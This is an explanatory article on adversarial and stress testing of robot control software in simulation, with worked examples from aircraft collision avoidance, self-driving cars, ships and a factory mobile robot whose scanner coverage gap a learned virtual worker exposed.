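# Adversarial testing of robot control software with learned policies

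## What is adversarial testing of a robot's control software?

Adversarial testing is a way of finding faults in a robot's control software in simulation, before they cause harm. A second program, the adversary, controls part of the robot's surroundings or sensor readings and varies it from run to run, searching for conditions under which the robot collides, falls, drops its load or breaks some other stated requirement. The adversary may be a simple search procedure. A learned adversary is a neural network trained over many simulated runs to cause failures. The system under test is the robot software, or the part of it, that the adversary tries to make fail.

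Adversarial testing has been used longer on cars and aircraft than on most other robots. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reviews applications to self-driving vehicles and aircraft collision-avoidance systems. The same ideas apply to smaller and slower machines.

### A delivery robot and a pedestrian

A woman in Tempe, Arizona, has sued Starship Technologies, which operates delivery robots, over an encounter with one in a parking garage in 2023. According to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026), the lawsuit alleges that the robot crossed in front of her, then reversed and knocked her down as she walked behind it. The robot then drove off and reversed a second time, according to a police report.

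A robot usually has a chain of software modules between its sensors and its wheels, each with its own inputs and outputs. Perception turns camera images and laser distance readings into a list of objects, such as a pedestrian two metres behind the robot, walking left at one metre per second. Localisation estimates where the robot is on its map. Prediction uses the pedestrian's position and speed to forecast where she will be over the next few seconds. Planning combines all of this into a path and a speed for the robot, and control converts them into motor commands. A safety stop often sits outside the chain. It reads a bumper or short-range sensor directly and cuts the motors when something comes too close, whatever path the planner has chosen.

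Designs differ in how they divide the software into components. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-stage design for cars: sensing, perception and localisation, planning, and control. Some systems replace the whole chain with one neural network that maps sensor data straight to driving actions. In modular systems, components typically communicate by publishing messages on a shared channel, as *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, 2018) explains. A tester with access to that channel can record or alter the messages.

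A collision while reversing could start in almost any of these modules. Perception might miss a person standing close behind the robot, prediction might place her a step further along than she is, or the planner might leave too little room. Errors also combine, so a half-second lag in perception may do no harm until the planner picks a tight path.

In a second Starship case, on 26 October 2026, one of the company's robots entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn, Estonia, against a red light. A bus driver braked sharply, the bus hit the robot, and up to nine people on board were injured. According to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, Starship attributed the misread signal to night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the pedestrian and vehicle signals. If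 the company is right, the failure began in perception and required several ordinary conditions at once. Wilkins (2026), in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*, quotes the company's head of operations as saying that "exceptional situations do occur". An adversarial test is an attempt to find such situations in a simulator before they occur in the real world.

### Policies, rewards and oracles

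A simulator computes, step by step, where the robot goes when its motors turn, what its sensors would register and how everything around it moves. Testers connect the control software to the simulator instead of to real sensors and motors. One run of the simulation from start to finish is called an episode.

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to its next action. In the notation of *DreamTest* (2026), which presents a method for testing trained agents, the agent observes *o*ₜ at step *t*, uses its policy π to select an action *a*ₜ = π(*o*ₜ), and receives a reward *r*ₜ. The policy is usually a neural network, and the reward is a number. Reinforcement learning runs many episodes and adjusts the network to make actions that led to a high total reward more likely.

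In an adversarial test, the agent is whatever surrounds the robot, such as a pedestrian. Its action might be the pedestrian's next step, and its observation the positions and speeds of both the pedestrian and the robot. Its reward might rise as the two get closer, with a bonus on contact. In *Using RL's exploitation to debug*, a post on the Interconnects blog, the researcher Nathan Lambert writes that if a robot already has a reward for working quickly with few failures, the adversary can simply use the negative of that reward. He argues that the method works because reinforcement learning tends to exploit any gap between the reward as written and the behaviour its designer intended. This well-known tendency spoils many attempts to teach a robot a task, but it can also expose the weak points of a finished controller. Negating the reward is probably too simple, though, since a simulated pedestrian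 could also earn reward by running into a parked robot.

An oracle is the automatic check that decides whether an episode counts as a failure. For the delivery robot it might require that the distance *d* to the pedestrian never drop below 0.3 metres while the robot is moving. Writing *v* for the robot's speed and □ for "at every moment", the requirement is

ψ = □(*d* ≥ 0.3 or *v* = 0).

Corso and colleagues state the general problem in the same terms. The adversary chooses a sequence of disturbances **x**, and the simulator turns it into a sequence of states **s** = *f*(**x**). Falsification is the search for any **x** for which *f*(**x**) violates ψ. Corso and colleagues distinguish this from finding the most likely failure, which is the aim of adaptive stress testing, and from estimating the probability that the system fails. A falsifying run shows that the robot can fail in the simulator,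 but not how often it would.

### Why random testing rarely meets rare failures

A tester could instead let the simulated pedestrian walk at random and wait for a collision. Suppose the robot hits her in one encounter out of 100,000. The tester would then need 100,000 episodes, on average, to see one collision, and about 300,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. At ten seconds per episode, 300,000 episodes take nearly five weeks of simulated time.

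Failures are hard to find for reasons other than rarity. Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023) add that the space of possible episodes is very large and that a system can fail in several distinct ways, so a search may find only one kind of failure. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* points out that the number of possible disturbance sequences grows exponentially with their length. If the pedestrian picks one of five moves every half second, a ten-second encounter can unfold in 5²⁰ ways, or about 95 trillion. A NASA poster by Lipkis and Agogino, *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, calls random sampling "inefficient, intractable, and misleading". It also warns that the common ways of speeding up the sampling introduce the biases of the experts who choose where to look.

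Engineers write fixed scenarios by hand or copy them from recorded data. For example, a pedestrian crosses from the left at walking pace, and the robot must stop. Because these scenarios are repeatable, they are good for checking that a new software version has not brought back an old fault. But they cover only what somebody thought of, and Lambert recalls from his short time as an engineer that the hard failures tend to be the ones nobody had imagined.

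Fuzzing relies less on the tester's imagination. It starts from an earlier test, such as one where the pedestrian passed 0.8 metres behind the robot, slightly changes her speed or starting point, and keeps the new version if it looks more promising. Many fuzzers fix all of the pedestrian's movements before the episode begins, whereas a learned adversary chooses an action at every step and can respond to the robot. For example, the pedestrian can step back when the robot brakes, then step in behind it when it starts reversing again. A random walk would almost never produce that sequence, and a fuzzer would have to reach it through intermediate versions that each looked promising.

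Whether training an adversary is worthwhile depends on the robot. The training takes many episodes of its own, and the adversary may not outperform a well-built fuzzer. If failures are common, random sampling will find them sooner and with less work.

### What an adversary may control

Corso and colleagues use the word "disturbance" for anything the adversary can change. In practice the choices fall into a few groups.

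- Other people and vehicles. The adversary steers a pedestrian, a cyclist or another car. Testers can keep the behaviour plausible by penalising moves that break given rules, such as traffic law.
- Physical forces, for instance a shove to a walking robot or a gust against a drone.
- Sensor errors. Timperley (2023), in *Breaking Bots*, lists dust on the lens, camera distortion and bad exposure. He also describes a small robot that parked itself by finding a strip of reflective tape with its laser scanner. When the test shifted the scanner's brightness readings up or down, the robot missed the spot or chose the wrong one, because the code compared brightness with a fixed threshold.
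- The scene. Lambert's example is a factory arm that moves objects from a pile to a conveyor belt. The adversary sets the objects' shapes and weights and the speed of the belt, and the arm has to cope.
- A module's inputs. The adversary alters the messages that pass between modules, for example by moving the pedestrian half a metre in the list that perception sends to the planner.

Testers were tampering with messages long before they used learned adversaries. Over five years, Hutchison and colleagues tested 17 robots, autonomy systems and software libraries with ASTAA, a system that replaces values in live messages with invalid or extreme ones, and found hundreds of bugs. One robot accelerated without limit when its measured speed became "not a number", because comparing that value with the speed limit always returned false.

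ASTAA takes its bad values from a prepared dictionary and inserts them at random moments. This method suits the bugs it finds. In the bug reports that Hutchison and colleagues analysed, simple checks on incoming data would have prevented 98 bugs and failed to prevent only 14. A learned adversary can look for failures in which every input is valid, by choosing the order and timing of ordinary events in response to the robot. For example, a pedestrian might step back and then forward again. No check on incoming data would reject that movement, so any fault lies in how the robot responds to it.

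### Testing with an adversary and training against one

Adversarial testing differs from adversarial training, which reinforcement learning researchers use to make controllers more robust. In a test, the robot's software stays fixed while the adversary learns, and engineers get a set of failures to study. Adversarial training produces a new controller, because the controller learns along with the adversary.

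Different aims require different adversaries. A controller can't learn from a training adversary it has no chance of beating, so designers commonly limit the adversary's strength. In one experiment, *Taming the Adversary* (2026) kept the disturbance within ±5 during training, then raised it to as much as 6 in evaluation to see how the controllers coped outside their training range. In another, it set the training limit at ±2.5 and included disturbances of 4 and 6 in the evaluation. A controller that has trained against one adversary still needs testing, preferably against a different one.

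A good test case is not always useful for training. In a comment on Lambert's post, a researcher who generates adversarial environments for robots suggested that covering a wider range of rare cases might improve a controller more than searching for the hardest ones.

### One chosen module, or any failure at all

A tester has to decide what kind of failure the adversary should look for. In targeted module testing, it looks for a failure caused by one chosen module. For example, the adversary might vary only the street lighting and the advertisements around a crossing, and earn reward only when the perception module misreads the signal and the robot drives into the road as a result. In open-ended generation, the adversary looks for any failure, often for many different ones, and engineers work out the cause afterwards. Lambert describes his own proposal as open-ended and contrasts it with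 research on policies that probe specific parts of the control architecture.

Targeted testing in this sense is narrower than module testing, which to engineers usually means running a module by itself. That practice is common. Liao and colleagues surveyed 100 people who work on testing self-driving software, more than half of them at research institutes. Of the 80 who worked on modular systems, three quarters tested individual modules. Of those, 70 per cent tested perception and 65 per cent planning, but only about 27 per cent tested control.

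Testing a module alone can reveal many bugs. More than half of the bugs ASTAA found came from tests of subsystems, many of which testers could run in isolation on altered recordings. This approach works for a planner that takes an input and returns a path. It doesn't work when the module's output affects its next input, because a robot that brakes earlier than it did in the recording should then receive different camera images. A bad output from an isolated module also may not matter. For example, perception can lose a pedestrian for a tenth of a second without the robot touching anyone. A targeted test with the whole robot in the loop succeeds only if an error in the chosen module causes the robot to fail.

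An open-ended search can treat the robot as a black box and use only whether it crashed. To attribute a crash to perception, the tester also needs a log of each module's output and an automatic check of whether each output was correct. The simulator can provide the correct answer for perception because it stores the true position of every object. A planner's output is harder to check because several different paths past the same pedestrian may all be acceptable.

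## How does a learning algorithm search for a failure?

A tester can easily find some failure, because a robot's surroundings can almost always make it fail. For example, a pedestrian can jump in front of a self-driving car, or an oncoming car can swerve across the road too late for anyone to react. Adaptive stress testing (AST) therefore searches for the most likely failure, the one that requires the least unusual behaviour from the robot's surroundings. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes the method and applies it to software that warns pilots of an impending collision. Researchers have since used it on cars and ships.

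### One step of adaptive stress testing

AST treats the search as a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model for reinforcement learning. The model consists of states, actions, a rule that gives the next state, and a reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, however the system got there. For the delivery robot and the pedestrian, one step goes like this:

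1. The adversary observes the state *s*, which includes the positions and speeds of the pedestrian and the robot.
2. It chooses a disturbance *x*, such as a change in the pedestrian's speed.
3. The simulator moves the pedestrian, sends new sensor readings to the robot's software, and computes the next state from the software's response.
4. The simulator outputs how probable the disturbance was and whether the new state belongs to *E*, the set of failure states.
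5. A reward function turns these outputs into a number, from which the adversary learns.

The probability comes from a disturbance model, *p*(*x* | *s*), which describes how often each disturbance occurs in ordinary life when the state is *s*. Testers write this model from expert knowledge or fit it to recorded data, as Stanford AI Lab explains. AST then looks for the disturbances that solve

maximise *p*(*x*₀ | *s*₀) × *p*(*x*₁ | *s*₁) × … × *p*(*x*ₙ₋₁ | *s*ₙ₋₁), where the final state *s*ₙ is in *E*.

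Lee and colleagues turn this into a reward with three cases:

- *R*(*s*, *x*) = *R*ᴇ if the episode is over and *s* is in *E*
- *R*(*s*, *x*) = −*d* if the episode is over and *s* is not in *E*
- *R*(*s*, *x*) = log *p*(*x* | *s*) at every other step

*R*ᴇ is a fixed bonus for causing a failure. The miss distance *d* measures how far the episode was from a failure, for example the smallest gap between the robot and the pedestrian. The adversary can use it to improve before causing any collisions. The logarithms reward ordinary behaviour. Adding them is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so among episodes that end in failure, the one with the highest total reward is also the most probable. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, but Lee and colleagues don't, because a discount would make late disturbances count for less than early ones.

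### A toy example

Suppose a legged robot receives three pushes in a row. Each push comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the robot falls if the pushes add up to more than 9. The sum has a standard deviation of √3, or about 1.73, so a fall requires a sum 5.2 standard deviations above the mean. Random sampling would produce a fall about once in ten million tries.

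For a standard normal distribution, log *p*(*x*) = −*x*²/2 − 0.92. Three pushes of 3 bring the robot to the brink of falling, and their squared terms lower the total log *p* by 13.5. A push of 9 followed by two of 0 has the same sum but lowers it by 40.5. The difference of 27 makes (3, 3, 3) about 530 billion times as likely as (9, 0, 0). The most likely fall is therefore just beyond (3, 3, 3), and an adversary has to learn to make three moderate pushes in the same direction.

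The adversary learns this only if the bonus is large enough. Let *d* be 9 minus the sum of the pushes, and set *R*ᴇ to 0. Three pushes of 3 give a total reward of about −16.3, while three pushes of 1 give about −10.3, including the penalty for missing by 6. An adversary that maximised this reward would push the robot gently and leave it standing. Falls become the better choice only when *R*ᴇ exceeds 6, so Lee and colleagues require a large gap between the bonus and the penalty. With a large enough bonus, the adversary gains nothing from a harder fall and can increase its reward only by making the fall more probable.

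### Tree search and deep reinforcement learning

For the aircraft tests, Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm familiar from game-playing programs. Each branch of the tree is a disturbance, and a path from the root to the end is an episode. At each node the algorithm takes the branch with the highest value of

*Q* + *c*√(log *N* / *n*),

where *Q* is the average reward that followed that branch in earlier episodes, *N* counts visits to the node, *n* counts visits to the branch, and *c* is a constant. The square root is large for branches with few visits, so the algorithm keeps going back to neglected ones. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a node, finishes the episode with random disturbances and updates *Q* along the path. Because a disturbance can take infinitely many values, the algorithm also limits how fast a node can sprout branches. With the settings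 of the aircraft tests, a node has about 25 branches after 100 visits.

This version of the search does not need access to the simulator's state. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) supplied the collision-avoidance software as a compiled program whose memory was hidden, so Lee and colleagues made each action a seed, a number that sets the simulator's random number generator. The same seed always produces the same disturbance in the same situation, so the search can return to any earlier point by replaying, from the start, the seeds that led there.

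Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network that takes in the state and outputs a probability distribution over disturbances. If part of the state is hidden, the network can carry a memory from step to step. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) used such a network to steer several ships at once towards a ship with automatic collision avoidance. The component models of the ship under test exposed only their inputs and outputs.

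Lee and colleagues class both tree search and training a network as reinforcement learning. Tree search returns a list of seeds that reproduces one failure from one starting position, and a new starting position requires a new search. A trained network is a policy that can respond to positions that were not in its training, and only the network is a learned adversary in the sense used here.

### Near-collisions between aircraft

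The system under test was a prototype of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb, descend or hold level when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS X was being developed to replace TCAS, the system then in use. The adversary controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow. They obeyed the first instruction after five seconds and any later one after three. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The miss distance was the distance between the aircraft at their closest approach.

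Lee and colleagues drew 100 two-aircraft encounters from a statistical model of US radar data and ran 2,000 iterations of tree search on each. They found a near-collision in 18. Plain random sampling found none in the same computing time. In another 100 encounters, with three aircraft converging on a point, tree search found 25. These rates do not estimate how often ACAS X fails in service, because the starting positions made conflict more likely and the search then looked for the worst outcomes.

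In several of the failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilots responded, so the aircraft told to climb was below the other by the time its pilot responded. Others required a pilot to maneuver hard against the instruction before obeying it, which real pilots rarely do. In the most useful failure, three aircraft coordinated in pairs, each received conflicting messages from the other two, and all three ended up with the same climb rate. The ACAS X team already knew of this flaw, which suggests that the search can find real design faults without any knowledge of the design.

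Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS on the same seeds and rewarded the search when one system failed and the other did not. They kept the ten best paths from each of 2,700 starting encounters. ACAS X alone failed in 28 of the 27,000 paths, and TCAS alone in 39. The ACAS X failures came from 10 distinct starting encounters and the TCAS failures from 22, which is probably the better comparison because paths from the same start may be nearly identical. Both counts agree with large random-sampling studies, in which ACAS X had 17 to 54 per cent fewer near-collisions than TCAS. A developer could use the same method to check whether a software update had introduced new failures.

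This kind of search can also test a single piece of flight software. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) used tree search to choose the waypoints and other inputs to a trajectory predictor.

### A pedestrian at a crossing

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied AST to cars and compared the two solvers. A simulated car approached a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. The car's simple car-following program braked for people in the road and ignored anyone still on the pavement. For each pedestrian, the adversary chose two components of acceleration and four errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity.

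| Starting positions | Tree search: simulator steps per run | Tree search: reward | Deep learning: simulator steps | Deep learning: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the centre of the car's lane | 4,910,000 | −131 | 800,000 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m from the centre | 18,500 | −38 | 800,000 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians, from opposite sides | 16,100,000 | −161 | 1,000,000 | −52 |

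Koren and colleagues conclude that deep reinforcement learning needed less than 1 per cent as many simulator steps as tree search. That holds for the first and last rows of their data but not the middle one, and only because they multiplied the average tree-search run by 100 to represent the runs needed for confidence in the result. The table gives the tree-search figures without that multiplication. Per run, deep reinforcement learning needed about a sixth and a sixteenth as many steps in the harder cases, and over 40 times as many in the easy one. This comparison is still rough, because the tree-search figure covers only the steps needed to find a collision, and the algorithm settles on its answer later.

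The deep-learning adversary earned a better reward in every case. Tree search had trouble reducing the sensor errors to zero, and with two pedestrians a single seed set the movements of both, so it could not reduce one pedestrian's movements without changing the other's. But a better reward in this study doesn't guarantee a likelier collision, because the reward does not exactly measure likelihood. At each ordinary step it was −log(1 + *M*), where *M* is the disturbance's distance from the average in units of standard deviation. In the toy example, this formula would score (9, 0, 0) at −2.3 and (3, 3, 3) at −4.2, which reverses their true order of likelihood.

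The easy case exposed a fault that an engineer could fix. A pedestrian kept walking and stepped off the kerb. The car had ignored her until then, so it had no time to stop. In the other two cases the pedestrian walked into the car, and Koren and colleagues suggest counting only collisions for which the car is responsible.

### Rewarding the adversary for nearly breaking a rule

AST needs a miss distance, which someone has to design for each new requirement. Temporal logic offers a way to calculate one automatically. A formula such as ψ = □(*d* ≥ 0.3 or *v* = 0), the delivery robot's safety requirement, has a robustness ρ, a number that is negative if the run breaks the requirement and positive if the run satisfies it with room to spare. The standard definition, which *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) also uses, takes the larger value for "or" and the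 smallest value over time for "at every moment". With *d* now the distance to the pedestrian and *v* the robot's speed, this gives

ρ = minₜ max(*d*ₜ − 0.3, −*v*ₜ).

If the robot never stops and passes the pedestrian at 0.5 metres, ρ is 0.2. If it passes at 0.1 metres while travelling at 0.5 metres per second, ρ is −0.2 and the test has found a failure. The algorithm searches for a failure by trying to bring ρ below zero.

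The formula compares metres with metres per second, so a change of units can change which runs look promising. A pedestrian who walks up to a parked robot brings ρ to 0, closer to failure than the pass at 0.5 metres, although the robot has done nothing wrong. Searching for the lowest robustness also has a different aim from AST. In the toy example, it would make all three pushes as hard as the rules permit, while AST would stop near (3, 3, 3).

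Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents*, write rules for the adversary in the same logic, for example that a car in front may not exceed the speed limit. The adversary receives its reward at the end of the episode. If it followed all its rules, the reward is the amount by which the robot violated its requirement. If it broke any, it receives a penalty that grows with the rank of the most important rule it broke, so it can't gain by breaking a major rule to satisfy a minor one.

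After two and a half hours of training, 71 per cent of episodes in a lane-change test with a simulated car ended in a collision. Another seven hours of training raised this to only about 76 per cent.

Qin and colleagues were mainly interested in reusing the adversary. They trained one on a 4 × 4 grid to corner an agent that ran away from it, and it succeeded from 163 of 240 starting positions (68 per cent), compared with about 10 per cent for adversaries that moved at random. On a 10 × 10 grid, without retraining, it lost most of its skill but still did far better than chance, succeeding from 9.3 per cent of starting positions compared with 0.3 per cent for a random adversary.

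Qin and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, an adversary that causes a failure from one starting position can cause one from another. Suppose it breaks the requirement by a margin τ from the first position, and its expected reward from the second differs by less than a small amount δ. Then it will break the requirement from the second position by at least τ − δ/γᵀ, where γ is the discount on later rewards and *T* is the length of the episode. The proof assumes that the adversary has learned an optimal or near-optimal strategy, which deep reinforcement learning does not guarantee. In the driving tests, some failing starting positions had no failing neighbours with similar expected reward, and Qin and colleagues suspect that incomplete training was the cause.

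Later results also support reusing a trained adversary to some extent. Sitorus and colleagues report that their ship adversary also worked in different encounters and could be made to work against another version of the collision-avoidance system. *Interpretable Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, 2026) describes an adversarial car that caused failures in traffic arrangements that were not in its training.

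### Learning against sampling

*Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (Chang, Vargas and colleagues, AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, 2026) compares a trained adversary with the cross-entropy method, which is simpler and trains no policy. The cross-entropy method draws a batch of manoeuvres from a template, keeps the most damaging, shifts the sampling towards them and repeats.

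In both tests the adversary drove a car ahead of others that used adaptive cruise control, and in the second test those cars could also change lanes. The adversary succeeded if the cars behind it crashed while it avoided the collision. The learned adversary received laser-scanner readings and controlled the throttle and steering. It earned reward for driving forward and fast during the run, and the robustness ρ affected its reward only at the end, when the sign of ρ decided success or failure.

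| | Failures per 1,000 samples | Seconds per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Single lane, cross-entropy | 528 | 3.6 |
| Single lane, learned adversary | 104 | 7.3 |
| Several lanes, cross-entropy | 118 | 2.2 |
| Several lanes, learned adversary | 155 | 7.2 |

With one lane, where a template can describe most of the useful manoeuvres, cross-entropy sampling did much better than learning. With several lanes, learning found about a third more failures per sample, but each of its simulations took more than three times as long. By these figures, cross-entropy sampling would still have found about two and a half times as many failures per hour.

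The argument for learning then rests on the kind of failure it finds. In the multi-lane test, the learned adversary's crashes scored 0.40 on a measure of severity and variety, against 0.23 for cross-entropy. Its driving also looked more like an ordinary driver's in both tests, but results varied too much between runs for that difference to mean much. Its coverage, or how evenly its failures spread over the possibilities, was slightly better with one lane and mixed with several. Sampling looks like the better choice in both tests for a tester who only wants many crashes quickly.

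### From a cheap simulator to a detailed one

All these methods use simulator steps, and each step takes a lot of computation in a detailed simulator that renders camera images and runs the full control software. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) first looks for a failure in a crude simulator, then adapts it to the detailed one with the backward algorithm.

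The algorithm treats the failure from the crude simulator as a demonstration. It places the adversary ten steps before the collision, where causing one is easier, and trains it in the detailed simulator. Once the adversary causes a failure from there, the algorithm moves the starting point back four steps and continues training, until the adversary can cause the failure from the beginning. The adversary explores as it learns, so it can depart from the demonstration where the two simulators differ. If the starting point moves back five times in a row without a failure, the algorithm drops the demonstration as an artefact of the crude simulator.

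They tested this on the pedestrian crossing, with a different simplification in each case.

| What the crude simulator simplified | Crude steps | Detailed steps with the backward algorithm | Detailed steps from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time step of 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s | 25,600 | 15,230 | 44,800 |
| State rounded to one decimal place | 57,200 | 2,840 | 46,800 |
| Tracking filter switched off | 112,000 | 2,750 | 44,800 |
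| No laser-based perception | 100,000 | 6,330 | 135,000 |

The method took 66 to 95 per cent fewer detailed steps than a search from scratch, but these figures leave out the crude steps. With the tracking filter off, it took more steps in total, so it saves time only if a crude step takes less than about 38 per cent as long as a detailed one. That condition is easy to meet with a slow industrial simulator. On NVIDIA's DriveSim, the backward algorithm took ten hours to find a failure in 4,060 steps. At that speed, a search of 44,800 steps would take more than four and a half days.

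In the first three cases, the adversary began with the network it had trained in the crude simulator. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer found that this approach failed completely in other cases where a network trained from scratch succeeded, perhaps because the pretrained network had stopped exploring. A more basic limitation is that some failures in the detailed simulator may have no counterpart in the crude one, and a search that starts from the crude simulator's failures is less likely to find them.

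Methods without a learned adversary can also reduce the amount of simulation needed. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2026) searches for failures using motion planning, which is normally used to find a robot's path, and re-simulates only part of a run at each iteration.

### What the search cannot establish

A search that finds nothing does not prove that the robot is safe. In 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, tree search found no near-collision, and Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one. A proof would have to cover every input the robot could receive, which is rarely feasible for a whole robot. Sitorus and colleagues describe a convention in which testers still consider a system safe if a finite search finds no failure, so a robot can pass because the adversary was badly trained.

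The most likely failure is only as credible as the disturbance model. If the third push in the toy example has a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the most likely fall moves from (3, 3, 3) to about (0.8, 0.8, 7.4), and falls become common, at about one in 300 tries. If the pushes instead come from a single gust of wind that pushes equally hard at all three steps, the most likely fall is still (3, 3, 3), but it happens about once in 740 tries. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances are independent from one step to the next, but wind, inattention and dirt on a lens are not.

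The models behind the experiments vary in quality. Koren and colleagues set their pedestrian's habits by hand, and their average pedestrian holds her course whatever the car does. The aircraft model is based on a large body of radar data, which makes its rankings more believable, but it leaves out the traffic alerts that ACAS X gives before its first instruction. Pilots who have heard an alert are less likely to climb suddenly into another aircraft's path, so some of the failures Lee and colleagues found are rarer in practice than their model implies.

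## What happened when an industrial mobile robot's controller was tested this way?

In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) tested the controller of a mobile robot that delivers parts around a car factory where people also walk. They connected the real control code to a simulator and trained a virtual worker to collide with the robot. The worker caused more collisions than random sampling did in most settings, and it exposed a gap in the coverage of the robot's laser scanners. Under one of the two rewards they tried, though, it often learned to make the robot stop and restart repeatedly without touching it.

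### The robot and the virtual worker

Cameras on the factory ceiling track the robot and any worker nearby, and the controller has a map of the fixed obstacles. At every step, the controller computes the best series of moves for the next few seconds and carries out only the first, a method called model predictive control. Huck and colleagues cite *Trajectory Generation for Mobile Robots in a Dynamic Environment* (Berlin, Hess and colleagues, 2021) for the details. The version described there plans 20 steps of 0.2 seconds, or four seconds ahead, and treats each moving obstacle as an ellipse that the robot must stay out of.

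In simulations by Berlin and colleagues, the robot avoided an obstacle that crossed its path, a slow one ahead of it and an oncoming one. The controller was given each obstacle's future position. Huck and colleagues started their tests from much the same three encounters, which they call crossing, overtaking and head-on, but with a worker whose movements the controller had to predict.

Laser scanners at the front and back provide a separate safety stop, which triggers if anything enters the field that a scanner monitors.

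At each step, the virtual worker chose a walking speed between 0 and 1.5 metres per second and a turning rate of up to 90 degrees per second in either direction. The simulator gave the controller the worker's current position and heading, so the test bypassed the camera tracking but covered prediction, planning, control and the scanner stop.

Any collision counted as a failure unless the worker walked into a stationary robot or ran into a moving robot from behind. Huck and colleagues excluded these collisions because neither kind reveals a fault in the robot. An episode ended when a failure occurred, the robot reached its goal, or 30 seconds passed.

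### Scoring the risk

The worker's reward came from a risk score, which the simulator calculated at every step. With *v*ᴴ and *v*ᴿ for the speeds of the human and the robot, and *d* for the distance between them in metres, the score was

- 100 × (1 + *v*ᴴ*v*ᴿ / (top human speed × top robot speed)) in a collision
- e⁻ᵈ if they were not touching and the robot was moving
- 0 otherwise.

A collision therefore scored between 100 and 200. A near miss at half a metre scored 0.61, and a robot passing two metres away scored 0.14. These small scores serve the same purpose as the miss distance in adaptive stress testing.

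Huck and colleagues call the formula a simplified heuristic. Because it multiplies the two speeds, a robot that hits a motionless worker at full speed scores only 100, the same as the gentlest contact. They don't say whether the two excluded kinds of collision earn the collision score. If those collisions do, a worker could collect 100 points per step by leaning on a parked robot, since an excluded collision doesn't end the episode. Applying the exclusions to the reward as well as to the oracle would prevent this.

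Unlike the score in adaptive stress testing, this score has no term for how likely the worker's behaviour is, so a collision that requires the worker to walk very strangely scores as high as one that could happen on any shift.

They turned the risk score into a reward in two ways. The cumulative reward gave the worker the risk score at every step. The maximum reward was zero until the last step, when it equalled the highest score of the episode. In both cases they trained the worker with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far the policy can change in each update.

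### More collisions, but few new kinds

Huck and colleagues combined the three starting positions with three scanner settings: no scanner, a field of 1.25 metres and a field of 2 metres. In each of these nine combinations, they ran the two learned adversaries and random sampling three times each with different random seeds, for a total of 81 runs of up to 20,000 episodes. Purely random workers kept walking into walls, so to make the comparison fairer, the random method left out any step that would hit a fixed obstacle.

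Huck and colleagues report that the adversary with the maximum reward outperformed random sampling in 24 of 27 configurations, and the adversary with the cumulative reward did so in 19. But their 27 configurations count each method separately, so two methods can be compared in only nine combinations of starting position and scanner. The figures may refer to pairs of runs, since three seeds in each of nine combinations also make 27. If so, the adversary with the maximum reward won 89 per cent of the pairs, but many of those wins are repeats in the same setting. They show the collision counts only for the 1.25-metre field, so the size of the advantage in other settings is unclear.

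One of the collisions revealed a fault that an engineer could fix, a gap at the robot's side between the front and rear scanner fields. Huck's dissertation, *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Human-Robot Systems* (2024), describes how the worker waited for the robot to pass, then stepped into the gap. The scanners could not trigger a stop, and the controller had little time to react. At 1.5 metres per second, a worker covers half a metre in a third of a second. In that time, the robot would slow by only about 0.3 metres per second if its deceleration were limited to 1 metre per second squared, as in Berlin and colleagues' simulations.

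Each scanner could pass its own test and still leave this gap. Huck argues that safety depends on how the parts of a system work together, so a system can be dangerous even when every part meets its specification.

To measure how varied the collisions were, Huck and colleagues sorted them by direction, speed and whether the scanner had already triggered a stop. This gave nine possible kinds of collision, or eight without a scanner. The table shows how many kinds each method found and the average running time for the two learned adversaries.

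| Start and scanner field | Kinds: maximum reward | Kinds: cumulative reward | Kinds: random | Hours per run: maximum | Hours per run: cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing, none | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 34 | 48 |
| Crossing, 1.25 m | 6 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 34 | 42 |
| Crossing, 2 m | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 26 | 48 |
| Head-on, none | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 53 | 65 |
| Head-on, 1.25 m | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 43 | 77 |
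| Head-on, 2 m | 7 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 28 | 49 |
| Overtaking, none | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 37 | 53 |
| Overtaking, 1.25 m | 7 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 35 | 78 |
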